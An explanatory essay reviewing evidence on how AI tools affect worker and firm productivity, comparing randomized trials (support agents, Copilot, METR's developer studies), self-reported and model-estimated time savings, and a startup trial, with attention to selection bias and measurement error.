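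The timing supports this estimate, because output jumped in the first month with the assistant. Agents who were simply improving quickly would have pulled ahead gradually. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also repeated the analysis using the date when the first person on each team got the assistant, which removes the effect of the manager's choice of who on the team went first. The estimated gain was larger, at 0.55 extra problems an hour instead of 0.30, so favouritism within teams probably did not inflate the original estimate.

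Staggered rollouts can also bias a standard regression, which may use agents who already have the assistant as the comparison for agents who get it later. If the early group is still getting better at using it, the later group's gain looks too small. Newer methods that avoid such comparisons gave similar results here.

The company had also run a randomized pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020. The researchers had no data on its control group, so they compared the treated agents with all other agents without the assistant. The result was similar, but it is not experimental evidence because the control group could not be identified.

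Customer-support agents worked faster with the AI assistant because they finished chats sooner and handled more of them at once. The share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction hardly changed. Less skilled agents gained about 30% in speed, while the most skilled gained little and lost a little quality. During software outages, agents who had used the assistant still did better than before they got it, so they had probably learned from its suggestions.

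### A randomized trial at Alibaba

Alibaba's experiment with 5,940 support agents, described earlier, did randomize access. It ran for four weeks in early 2024 on the shopping site Taobao, and every agent had less than a year's experience. *Generative AI in Action* reports the effects of having the assistant and of using it:

| Outcome | Average | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
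| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | 3.46 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Dissatisfied customers | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contact within three days | 38% | Not significant | Not significant |

The time savings are small in absolute terms. Agents with AI access identified the problem about three seconds faster and finished each chat about five seconds faster. Agents handled 2.7 chats at once on average, so saving five seconds on one chat may free only about two seconds of an agent's time.

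Customers were happier with the service but came back with the same problem as often as before. The researchers point out that Alibaba's rules on what agents could offer, such as refunds and exchanges, did not change during the trial. The assistant could help an agent explain the rules faster and more politely, but it could not give a customer a refund that the rules didn't allow. A company that measured only ratings or only repeat contacts would have misjudged the assistant's effect.

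The gain in speed at Taobao was much smaller than in the GPT-3 study, probably because the work was different. The software company's customers had technical problems that took about 40 minutes to diagnose and fix. Taobao's chats lasted about eight minutes and followed standard procedures, and the assistant helped mainly at the start.

At Alibaba, too, weaker agents seemed to gain most. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth of agents and lowered them by 0.28 points for the highest-rated fifth, whose customers also came back slightly more often. The researchers suggest that the assistant led the best agents to spend more time in other chats and keep customers waiting.

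Chance may explain part of this pattern. After an unusually bad or good month, agents tend to return to their usual performance, with or without AI. The average rating of the lowest-rated agents with the assistant rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98. An effect of 0.81 therefore implies that equally low-rated agents without the assistant did not improve at all, which would be surprising.

### GitHub Copilot at three companies

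*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines results from the largest set of trials in software development, which covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company randomly chose which developers or teams would get GitHub Copilot first. The trials took place in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot was an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines of code.

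Developers who used Copilot because they were offered it completed 26.08% more pull requests, used here as a count of finished tasks. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. The trials are good evidence of a gain, but it could be modest or very large.

| Company | Trial period | Change in pull requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
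| Microsoft | September 2022 – April 2023 | +27% | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | July – December 2023 | +18% | −19% to 55% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | September – October 2023 | +54% | −30% to 138% |
| Combined | | +26% | 6% to 46% |

The combined figure gives more weight to more precise results, so Microsoft's results receive 64% of the weight. Accenture abandoned an earlier trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Including that trial, with assumptions about who had used Copilot, lowers the combined gain to 21%, with an interval from 2% to 41%.

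The interval is this wide, even with thousands of developers, partly because output varies so much. At Microsoft, the standard deviation of weekly pull requests was 1.7 times the mean. Take-up was also slow. In the first two weeks, only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers who were offered Copilot signed up. If each of them gained 27%, the average for the whole group would rise by 2.3%. Take-up reached 42.5% after reminders in February 2023, but by April the control group was asking for Copilot too, and Microsoft ended the trial early.

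Cui and colleagues also estimated Copilot's effect without using the experiments, by tracking how developers' output changed when they adopted it. This gave a gain of 8% at Microsoft, compared with 27% in the experiment, and 53% at Accenture, compared with 18%. The experimental confidence intervals are wide enough that both differences could be due to chance. If the differences are real, selection bias lowered the non-experimental estimate at Microsoft and raised it at Accenture, even though both companies used the same tool.

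Evidence on quality is also mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the code, but at Accenture the success rate for compiling code fell by 17%. Two of the six researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

### Developers who were slower but felt faster

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, randomized tasks instead of people (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

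This design compares each developer's AI tasks with the same developer's other tasks, so differences in skill between developers add little noise. Each task is also defined before the coin toss, so splitting the work into smaller pieces with AI can't raise the count.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning forecast even larger cuts, averaging 39% and 38% respectively.

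The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged what AI would change. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

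Becker and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to the setting. The developers knew their projects very well, and the projects had strict standards and averaged more than a million lines of code. The same tools might have made a newcomer to a small project much faster.

The trial's small size also leaves room for doubt. The raw gap in average time was 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be harder, according to the developers' forecasts, and adjusting for this reduced the gap to 19%. The developers also reported their own times, though recordings provided a check on some of them. The result is decent evidence that early-2025 tools did not bring these developers the large gain they perceived, but weaker evidence that the tools slowed them down by as much as a fifth.

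### How selection returned to a randomized trial

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task. Ten developers from the earlier trial returned and 47 new ones joined. They submitted more than 800 tasks, and a coin toss again decided which ones they could do with AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the team considers the results unreliable.

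METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for returning developers (95% interval for the change: −38% to +9%) and by 4% for new ones (−15% to +9%), though both intervals include zero. The original study estimated a 19% increase. If that estimate and the one for returning developers were independent, chance would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. But only 10 of the original 16 developers returned, and the pay and tasks had also changed.

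Selection bias returned because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because random assignment would have barred them from using AI on half their tasks. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably led more to refuse. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the study. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

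Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks comparable, but it covers only the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 50% on the other two. If the developer submits only the eight, the measured saving is 5%, although AI would save 14% across all ten.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of them. This is a worse problem because it happens after the coin toss, so the two groups of tasks are no longer comparable. In a hypothetical trial, each group has ten tasks, five that would take one hour without AI and five that would take three. AI saves 10%, so the AI tasks take 1.8 hours on average. If developers abandon two of the three-hour tasks in the no-AI group, the remaining eight average 1.75 hours, and AI seems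 to make work 3% slower. METR adjusts for forecast task length, which should correct only part of this error.

Timekeeping had also become harder, because developers often did something else while an agent worked, and some used several agents at once. If they counted all of that time towards the agent's task, tasks done with AI would appear to take more of the developers' time than they did.

METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers, because the people and tasks missing from the data are the ones for which developers expected the largest gains. This is plausible but depends on those expectations being roughly right, and in the earlier trial developers were badly wrong about the average effect. They may still have been right about which tasks suit AI best.

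An outside analyst, TFD (2026), examined this using METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD found a time saving of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the others, which fits METR's view. However, TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference, and did not calculate the uncertainty. TFD's deliberately generous guess is a 20% saving overall, assuming that half the tasks and developers are missing and would have shown large gains.

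*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* reported in 2024 that AI helped a company's scientists discover 44% more materials. The paper was widely cited, but in May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data. A randomized rollout like the one the paper described is a strong design, but readers also need to know where a study's data come from and whether anyone else has examined them.

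### Ways to repair the design

METR proposes several new designs, each with a drawback. The closest to the original is a shorter, more intensive trial with higher pay. Developers who refuse to give up AI for months may agree to do so for a week or two. If tasks take two hours on average, raising the pay for 800 tasks from $50 to $150 an hour would cost an extra $160,000. A short trial would also miss gains that take months to develop.

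Researchers could instead set the tasks themselves, so that developers cannot hold any back, but set tasks tend to be tidier than real ones. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, lists a 2023 experiment in which developers with Copilot finished a small web server 56% faster. Becker and colleagues object that the models' training data probably included many similar programs. As a compromise, researchers could draw tasks at random from a project's open issues, which keeps the work real without letting developers choose it.

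Randomizing developers instead of tasks would stop them from holding back particular tasks. But each developer would risk losing AI for the entire trial, so even more AI enthusiasts would refuse to take part. The trial would also be less precise, since it would compare 57 people with one another instead of hundreds of tasks within each person's work.

METR's other options are usage data, questionnaires and tests of agents working alone. These avoid refusals because nobody has to give up AI, but they lack a randomized comparison. Tests of agents working alone measure what an agent can do, but not how much it adds to the output of a developer who must instruct it and check its work.

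A trial could also compare a new agent with last year's tools instead of with no AI. Far fewer developers would object, but the result would show only what a company gains by upgrading.

### Trials of newer agents

Researchers can avoid the refusals by recruiting people who do not use agents yet. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial that did this. Starting in March 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Code, its coding agent, to 400 randomly chosen social scientists for two months, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers.

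Six months is short for a social science paper, so the extra projects may still lead to publications. They may also be projects that researchers would once have thought not worth the effort. Many in the control group used AI too. For example, 25% of them used it to clean data, compared with 34% of those with access to the agent. The gap was 7 percentage points for data analysis and 11 for checking results. If the 14% gain came only from these additional users, they would have had to start more than twice as many projects. More likely, the agent also helped people who already used simpler AI tools.

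Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own, and they had produced more research than non-adopters. The randomized comparison found no such increase in papers, so the voluntary adopters may have been more productive to begin with. They may also have been the researchers who benefit most from the agents, or have had more time to finish their work. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so an independent replication would be valuable.

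Microsoft's figures for its own engineers cover a much larger group but don't come from a randomized trial. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied engineers who used Claude Code or a similar agent, Copilot CLI, in the first full week of January 2026. Over the next four months, these engineers completed 24% more pull requests than the researchers predicted from the output of colleagues who never used either tool (95% interval: 14.5% to 33.7%). Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so this is an estimate of what agents add to earlier AI tools.

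As a check, the researchers pretended that the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect (an estimate of −1.1%), so early adopters probably weren't already pulling ahead that autumn. But the check can't rule out that some engineers tried an agent in January because they were just starting a big coding project.

A second analysis compares different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers completed 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on at least five days than in weeks when they used none. Agent use and pull requests both rise in weeks full of coding and fall in weeks of holiday or meetings, which resembles the activity bias in advertising. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat the result only as an association.

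The studies differ so much in design and tools that their results are not competing estimates of one effect:

| Workers | Comparison | AI tool | Period | Result (95% interval, where available) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agents, software company | Staggered rollout | GPT-3 assistant | 2020–2021 | 15% more problems solved per hour |
| Developers, three companies | Randomized people and teams | Copilot autocomplete | 2022–2023 | 26% more pull requests (6 to 46) |
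| Support agents, Alibaba | Randomized people | Qwen assistant | Early 2024 | Chats 1.1% shorter |
| Open-source developers | Randomized tasks | Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 | February–June 2025 | 19% more time per task (2 to 39) |
| Open-source developers, returning | Randomized tasks | Newer tools, including agents | From August 2025 | 18% less time (38 less to 9 more) |
| Open-source developers, new | Randomized tasks | Newer tools, including agents | From August 2025 | 4% less time (15 less to 9 more) |
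| Microsoft engineers | Adopters and non-adopters | Claude Code, Copilot CLI | January–April 2026 | 24% more pull requests (15 to 34) |
| Social scientists | Randomized people | Claude Code | From March 2026 | 14% more projects, no more papers |

None of the randomized trials in the table tested late-2026 models on professional developers. As of December 2026, the GPT-3 results are nearly six years old and the Copilot results more than three. METR's slowdown comes from models about a year and a half older than those in use now. Neither the 26% gain nor the 19% slowdown is a good estimate for a developer who now hands whole tasks to an agent.

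Publication adds to the delay. A large technology firm ran a trial of AI tools for sales and support workers in 2024 and 2025, but the trial's registry entry, *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (Bloom and Moore, 2026), dates from May 2026 and contains no results. The firm had already done its own analysis by then, so the registration offers weaker protection against selective reporting.

### When more output is not more value

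A count of completed tasks can rise without any more work getting done. If a developer submits ten changes in two pull requests instead of one, the count doubles. Lines of code are no better a measure, because AI may write 50 lines where 30 would do. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers produced 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, yet they took longer to finish.

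Code has no value to customers until the company releases it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Coding agents made developers more productive at writing code, but reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision, so the gain in finished software was smaller. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* similarly reports that developers with AI wrote much more code, but that the number of new releases did not increase as much.

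AI can also make work less accurate or reduce how much workers learn, and measuring only the time taken would miss these effects. Imas describes an experiment with 758 management consultants in which GPT-4 made them 25% faster and improved their work on tasks that suited it. On tasks beyond its abilities, consultants with GPT-4 did 19 percentage points worse than those without it. In another experiment, 52 software engineers learned a new programming library. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, which was not a statistically significant difference, and scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it.

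Time saved can overstate AI's value when AI changes which tasks people take on. If a task takes a developer two hours with AI and 20 without, AI appears to save 18 hours. But if the result is worth only five hours of the developer's time, nobody would do the task without AI, and the gain is three hours, the five the result is worth minus the two spent on it. A trial that ignores such tasks misses this gain and so understates AI's benefit.

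Trials can avoid many of these problems by measuring how well the work achieves its purpose as well as how fast it is done. Imas summarizes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading of each scan by two radiologists. AI support cut the number of readings by 44% and raised the number of cancers found at screening from 262 to 338. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. The trial therefore also counted cancers found between screenings, and there were 82 with AI support and 93 without. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the lighter workload led radiologists to miss more cancers.

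## Self-reported and estimated time savings

When workers report that AI saves them five hours a week, they know roughly how long their tasks took with AI but have to guess how long the tasks would have taken without it. Some researchers instead give an AI model a record of the work and have the model guess. In both cases, the hours saved are the guessed time minus the actual time, so any error in the guess carries over to the estimate.

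### Four sources of error

Workers may misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI. If a worker thinks a two-hour task would have taken five hours without AI, but it would really have taken three, the claimed saving is three hours and the true saving is one. Workers can even think AI saved them time when it slowed them down, as developers did in METR's early-2025 trial.

Surveying only AI users inflates the average time saving. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults and found that 33% of workers used AI at least monthly and saved an hour or more a week. Since 45% of workers were users, the share would have been 73% in a survey limited to them. The 9% of workers who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of the hours saved. If such workers made up 18% of a sample instead of 9%, the average saving would rise by at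 least 45%.

The definition of a user matters too. US Census Bureau data put the share of workers who use AI on the job at about 55%, according to CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?*

A third error is to leave out the time people spend checking and fixing AI output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests, for example to ask for a correction. That count excludes any checking they did outside the chat. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. Reading it all would use up much of the time they had saved, but employees who don't may miss mistakes that someone has to fix later.

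Finally, saved time does not automatically become output. In Suh and Oh's Korean survey, the two were almost unrelated.

### What technical workers and scientists report

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers how much AI had sped up their tasks. The median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast. METR also asked three questions about the value of their work, including how long it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's, and how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, a team would have to hire as a replacement. The median answers to these questions were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times.

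Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. They gave all three answers in early 2026, so they were recalling the March 2025 figure from a year earlier. METR notes that the recalled figure roughly matches what the developers in its trial believed in early 2025, but those developers were wrong, so the match gives little reason to trust the figure.

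METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR leans towards thinking that the staff knew about its earlier findings and lowered their estimates, making them more accurate. The staff may instead have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less.

METR looked closely at seven people who had given at least two value estimates of ten times or more. It could see public output from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only one of the seven clearly seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, and METR suspected that even this person's output had grown more in quantity than in value.

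Selection is also a problem, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI.

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK and reported an average saving of nearly seven hours a week. The average includes only scientists who reported a net saving, according to THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). If a fifth of the respondents had saved nothing, the average for everyone would be about 5.6 hours. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that the scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users.

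Among scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the time saved on checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. The word "net" suggests that their answers already exclude this time. If not, someone who saved seven hours and spent a quarter of them checking would be left with 5.25 hours.

The scientists put most of the saved time back into research, but 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Faster analysis may only lengthen that backlog if a laboratory can't run more experiments.

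### Estimates from coding transcripts

METR has also tried a method that doesn't depend on workers' memories. It collected 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff had used the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. For each person and day, METR calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI

METR measured the time spent with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was working with several agents.

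METR estimated the time without AI in two steps. One AI model condensed each session but kept the code changes. A second model, GPT-5, then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same successful results. METR told GPT-5 to exclude failed or abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, and repairs to trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

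If an engineer types messages in 12 ten-minute windows, or two hours in total, and GPT-5 estimates that the results would have taken eight hours without AI, the savings factor is 4. The estimated factors for METR's staff ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

To validate the method, METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated 26 of their own sessions, and one judged another eight from the resulting code changes and task descriptions. GPT-5's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and usually higher. The correlation was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, so GPT-5's estimates did distinguish large tasks from small ones. But the human figures were also guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI, so the comparison can't reveal an error common to both sets of estimates.

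The measure of time spent with AI is rough as well. It counts ten minutes for a single short message but leaves out the half hour an engineer might spend reading an agent's code without typing. When METR asked several staff members at the end of the day how much faster Claude Code had made them, all their answers were below the calculated factor.

The person with the highest factor ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. In METR's early trial, developers worked on one task at a time, so that design could miss gains from running agents in parallel. But the extra tasks may be less valuable, in which case the factor exaggerates the gain.

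METR treats the factors as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain, partly because they cover only the work people did with Claude Code. If a researcher uses Claude Code for four hours with a factor of 4 and then spends four hours in meetings, the day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI. The factor for the whole day is 20 ÷ 8, or 2.5.

### Estimates from published code and conversations

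Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, adapted METR's method to the public code repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an engineer would need to write each accepted code change without AI, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It then calculated a daily total of these estimated hours for each of 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, the total was at least 24 hours on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier.

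The 2% is only two days out of 101, but the share was also small, at about 1%, in the second half of 2025, when there were far more days to count. So these engineers' output, as measured by the models, has probably grown, but it is harder to estimate how much time AI saved them.

The three models ranked the changes in nearly the same order, but their estimates of how long each change would take differed. For a typical change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimate were too high by that factor, 24 hours of estimated work would be less than ten hours of actual work. Epoch also divided each change's hours among the days on which the contributor had recorded code for it, so a week's work recorded all at once would count as one day's output. Epoch describes its result as an upper bound on time saved, not as causal evidence.

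Anthropic has a much broader estimate, based on 100,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude. Claude itself estimated that the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI and that AI cut the time by about 80%.

Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. The correlation between Claude's estimates and the actual times was 0.46 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.67 for developers' own estimates. This test was harder than METR's because it used actual times and Claude saw only each task's title and description. Claude also tended to overestimate how long short tasks took, which would exaggerate the time saved on quick requests.

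The 80% figure excludes time people spend on the task after the conversation. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes in the chat and another 30 minutes of checking and correcting, the saving is 47%.

Anthropic also extrapolated from these savings to the US economy. Assuming that everyone adopts current AI within ten years, it calculated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. In January 2026, Anthropic multiplied the time savings by Claude's estimated success rate on each task, which reduced the figure to 1.2 points, or to 1.0 when it used data from software that businesses had connected to Claude. This adjustment may be too small, because it treats a failed attempt as saving no time when the attempt may have wasted time.

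### Work that people would otherwise have skipped

AI can change which tasks people take on, which economists call task substitution. Estimates based on transcripts and code value each of these tasks at the time it would have taken without AI, even if people would never have spent that long on it.

Suppose a dashboard that displays a company's data takes ten hours to build without AI and one hour with it. An analyst has ideas for five dashboards, worth 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2 hours of working time. Only the first is worth building without AI, but all five are worth building with it.

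| What to count | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the old work | 1 dashboard × 9 hours | 9 hours |
| Change in value after subtracting time spent | (27 − 5) − (12 − 10) | 20 hours |
| Time saved on the new work | 5 dashboards × 9 hours | 45 hours |

The first figure is too low because it leaves out the four new dashboards. The last is too high because it counts ten hours of work for every dashboard, although the analyst would have spent at most two hours on the least useful one. An estimate based on a transcript would give the 45-hour figure.

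In a post on task substitution, METR (2026) shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the true gain lies between these two bounds. In its example, an engineer completes four documents and four pull requests a day, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer completes eight a day instead of four. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work takes eight hours but would have taken 12 without AI, a gain of 50%.

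The gap between the bounds widens as AI improves. In a second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, and the bounds are 67% and 200%. The true gain is 124% if documents and pull requests are equally important and each is worth more when there is more of the other.

METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it easy "Cadillac tasks". Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, show that the upper bound can exceed the true gain by any factor if people did almost none of this work before. One of the two researchers started building personal apps only when Claude Code could produce a working app from a single request. The apps would once have taken months, but the researcher had hardly built any before, which suggests that they weren't worth much.

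Tasks that people would not do without AI seem to be common. METR cites an internal Anthropic survey in which staff said they would otherwise not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. When METR validated its transcript method, one employee would have skipped 3.5 of eight code changes without AI, and those changes made up about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without it. Counting them as worthless would cut a savings factor of 4 to about 2.1, which is too low because the employee presumably had some use for them.

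Even in a randomized trial, the time saved on tasks may differ from the value gained if access to AI changes which tasks people choose. Some developers in the trial that METR began in August 2025 said they chose different types of tasks because they had agents.

METR thinks Anthropic's estimate for the economy is probably too high, even though weighting each kind of work by the time people spent on it before AI might suggest that it is a lower bound. People bring Claude the requests it handles best, but the calculation applies the savings on those requests to all work of the same kind. For example, Claude may save 80% of the time on a memo when someone supplies all the material, but far less on a memo that requires talking to five colleagues first.

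The bounds also assume that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. Someone who overestimates AI may spend too much time on tasks where it helps little, so the true gain could be smaller than the lower bound.

### What makes these estimates worth having

Estimated time savings usually cost much less to collect than experimental results. METR used transcripts already produced during ordinary work, and Epoch used public records. Surveys can cost more. METR paid about 70% of its survey respondents an average of $200 each, or nearly $50,000 in total. But a trial with 800 two-hour tasks would cost $240,000 at the $150 an hour METR paid in its first trial.

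Self-reported and estimated time savings are more up to date than trial results and cover more kinds of work. METR published respondents' views of March 2026 tools within about two months, while many of the best-known trials tested much older systems. The conversations in Anthropic's data include legal, teaching and management tasks, which few trials have covered.

Self-reports and estimates of time savings may become the main source of evidence in jobs where people refuse to work without AI. Randomized trials also become more expensive as AI improves, because their budgets must cover the extra hours spent on tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

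Even a rough upper bound can rule out some claims. If an estimate that is probably too high gives a savings factor of 1.5, a tenfold gain is very unlikely.

Reported savings could rise faster than actual savings, even if the same survey is repeated every year. Comparing years would cancel out a constant exaggeration, but exaggeration from task substitution probably grows as AI makes more tasks quick enough to be worth doing.

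### Calibration with a small randomized sample

A company can learn how far to trust easily obtained estimates by running a small trial alongside them. METR suggests validating its transcript method this way, and the same approach would work for a survey.

Suppose 2,000 developers report each month how much time AI saves them. The company picks 100 of them at random, and for two weeks a coin toss decides whether they can use AI on each task already in their queue. These developers report an average saving of 30%, but their measured saving is 12%, so their reports are 2.5 times too high. If reported savings across the company later rise to 40%, dividing by 2.5 gives a corrected estimate of 16%.

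This correction assumes that people always exaggerate by the same factor. If they instead always add 18 percentage points, the corrected estimate is 22%. The company would need to repeat the trial at a different level of reported savings to see which rule fits better.

The trial's uncertainty also carries over to the corrected estimate. If the 95% confidence interval around the 12% runs from 2% to 22%, the corrected estimate of 16% could be anywhere from about 3% to 29%. A trial with too small a sample is therefore not much help, even if thousands of people answer the survey. Gordon and colleagues' method of predicting ad effects from past experiments follows the same logic.

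The company has to choose both the people and the tasks. If developers refuse to take part or hold back tasks, as in METR's second trial, the measured saving will probably be too low, and the company will reduce everyone's reported savings too much. Keeping the trial short and taking tasks from the existing queue makes this less likely.

This kind of trial corrects guesses about time but not about value, because it doesn't show what people would have worked on without AI. To learn that, the company could take AI away from randomly chosen teams for a month. Reviewers who don't know which teams had AI could then judge what each team delivered.

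METR suggests another test: asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a month, and then actually taking it away with some probability. In its survey, which posed the question hypothetically, the median respondent would have sacrificed 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. The answers varied widely, and some exceeded the respondent's entire estimated wage.

People would have a reason to answer carefully if they could actually lose AI. The company could draw a price at random and, if it is at least as high as the amount a person named, pay them that price to give up AI. Someone who named too much could miss a good offer, and someone who named too little could have to accept a bad one. The answers would only measure what AI is worth to the worker, and most of the benefit may go to the employer, so METR recommends asking employers too. Among people who named the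 same amount, only the random price decides who loses AI, so the company could also compare the output of those who lost it with the output of those who kept it.

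## Effects on whole firms and the economy

Researchers can rarely run a randomized trial of AI's effect on whole firms. Although a company can withhold a tool from a random half of its workers, nobody can stop a random half of an industry from using AI. Most studies therefore compare firms that chose AI with firms that did not. In one large trial that randomized firms, the treated firms earned nearly twice as much revenue as the others.

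### A trial with 515 startups

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) studied startups in a three-month training programme run by the business school INSEAD. Revenue in the treatment group was 1.9 times as high as in the control group. But according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, startups in both groups got AI models, credits to run them and technical training.

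Buteau explains in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that the groups differed only in a one-hour weekly workshop. The 255 treated startups studied companies that had reorganized their work around AI, such as one that automated all eight steps of collecting payments from customers. The other 260 took a standard course on entrepreneurship. The 1.9 figure therefore measures the effect of learning where to use AI among founders who already had it. The effect of getting AI in the first place could be larger or smaller.

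INSEAD's summary nevertheless calls the results "causal evidence that AI improves firm performance". This is plausible, since treated startups found 2.7 more uses for AI, or 44% more, but it assumes that the workshops raised revenue only through AI. The case studies also showed founders how to test several prototypes at once and manage with a small team, which might help a startup even if it finds no more uses for AI. The researchers' estimate that each extra use raises revenue by 26% depends on the same assumption. A 26% gain compounded 2.7 times multiplies revenue by about 1.9, so the estimate divides the whole revenue gap among the extra uses.

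INSEAD and Harvard both report the 1.9 revenue figure without a confidence interval. The interval is probably wide, because only about a third of the startups had any revenue at the start and the gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, roughly the top 25 treated firms. If the standard deviation of revenue were five times the mean, a trial of this size would give an interval from about 1.0 to 2.8. Other results depend less on a few firms with very large gains. Treated startups completed 12% more tasks, and the share with paying customers was 11 percentage points higher.

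The amount of outside capital that treated founders said they hoped to raise fell by 39.5%. Harvard's article takes this as proof that AI lets firms grow without a matching increase in inputs. But the figure reflects only stated hopes, and the founders may have learned to ask for less, since one of the case studies featured a company that had put off raising venture capital.

Only 1.6% of the startups dropped out, so attrition is not a serious concern. But the trial lasted only ten weeks, and founders reported some of the data themselves. A large company may also need years for a reorganization that a young one can finish in days.

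### Which firms adopt AI

Firms that adopt AI tend to be doing better than other firms before they adopt it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. In the UK data, firms with more employees, higher output per worker and higher wages were more likely to use AI.

This pattern makes sense because a large firm can spread the cost of setting up AI over more staff, and a firm that pays well can hire people who know how to use it. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US finance chiefs for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that 36% of firms that had not invested in AI gave untrained workers as a reason. McElheran (2026) reports that management practices in US manufacturing also affect whether firms use industrial AI and what they get out of it.

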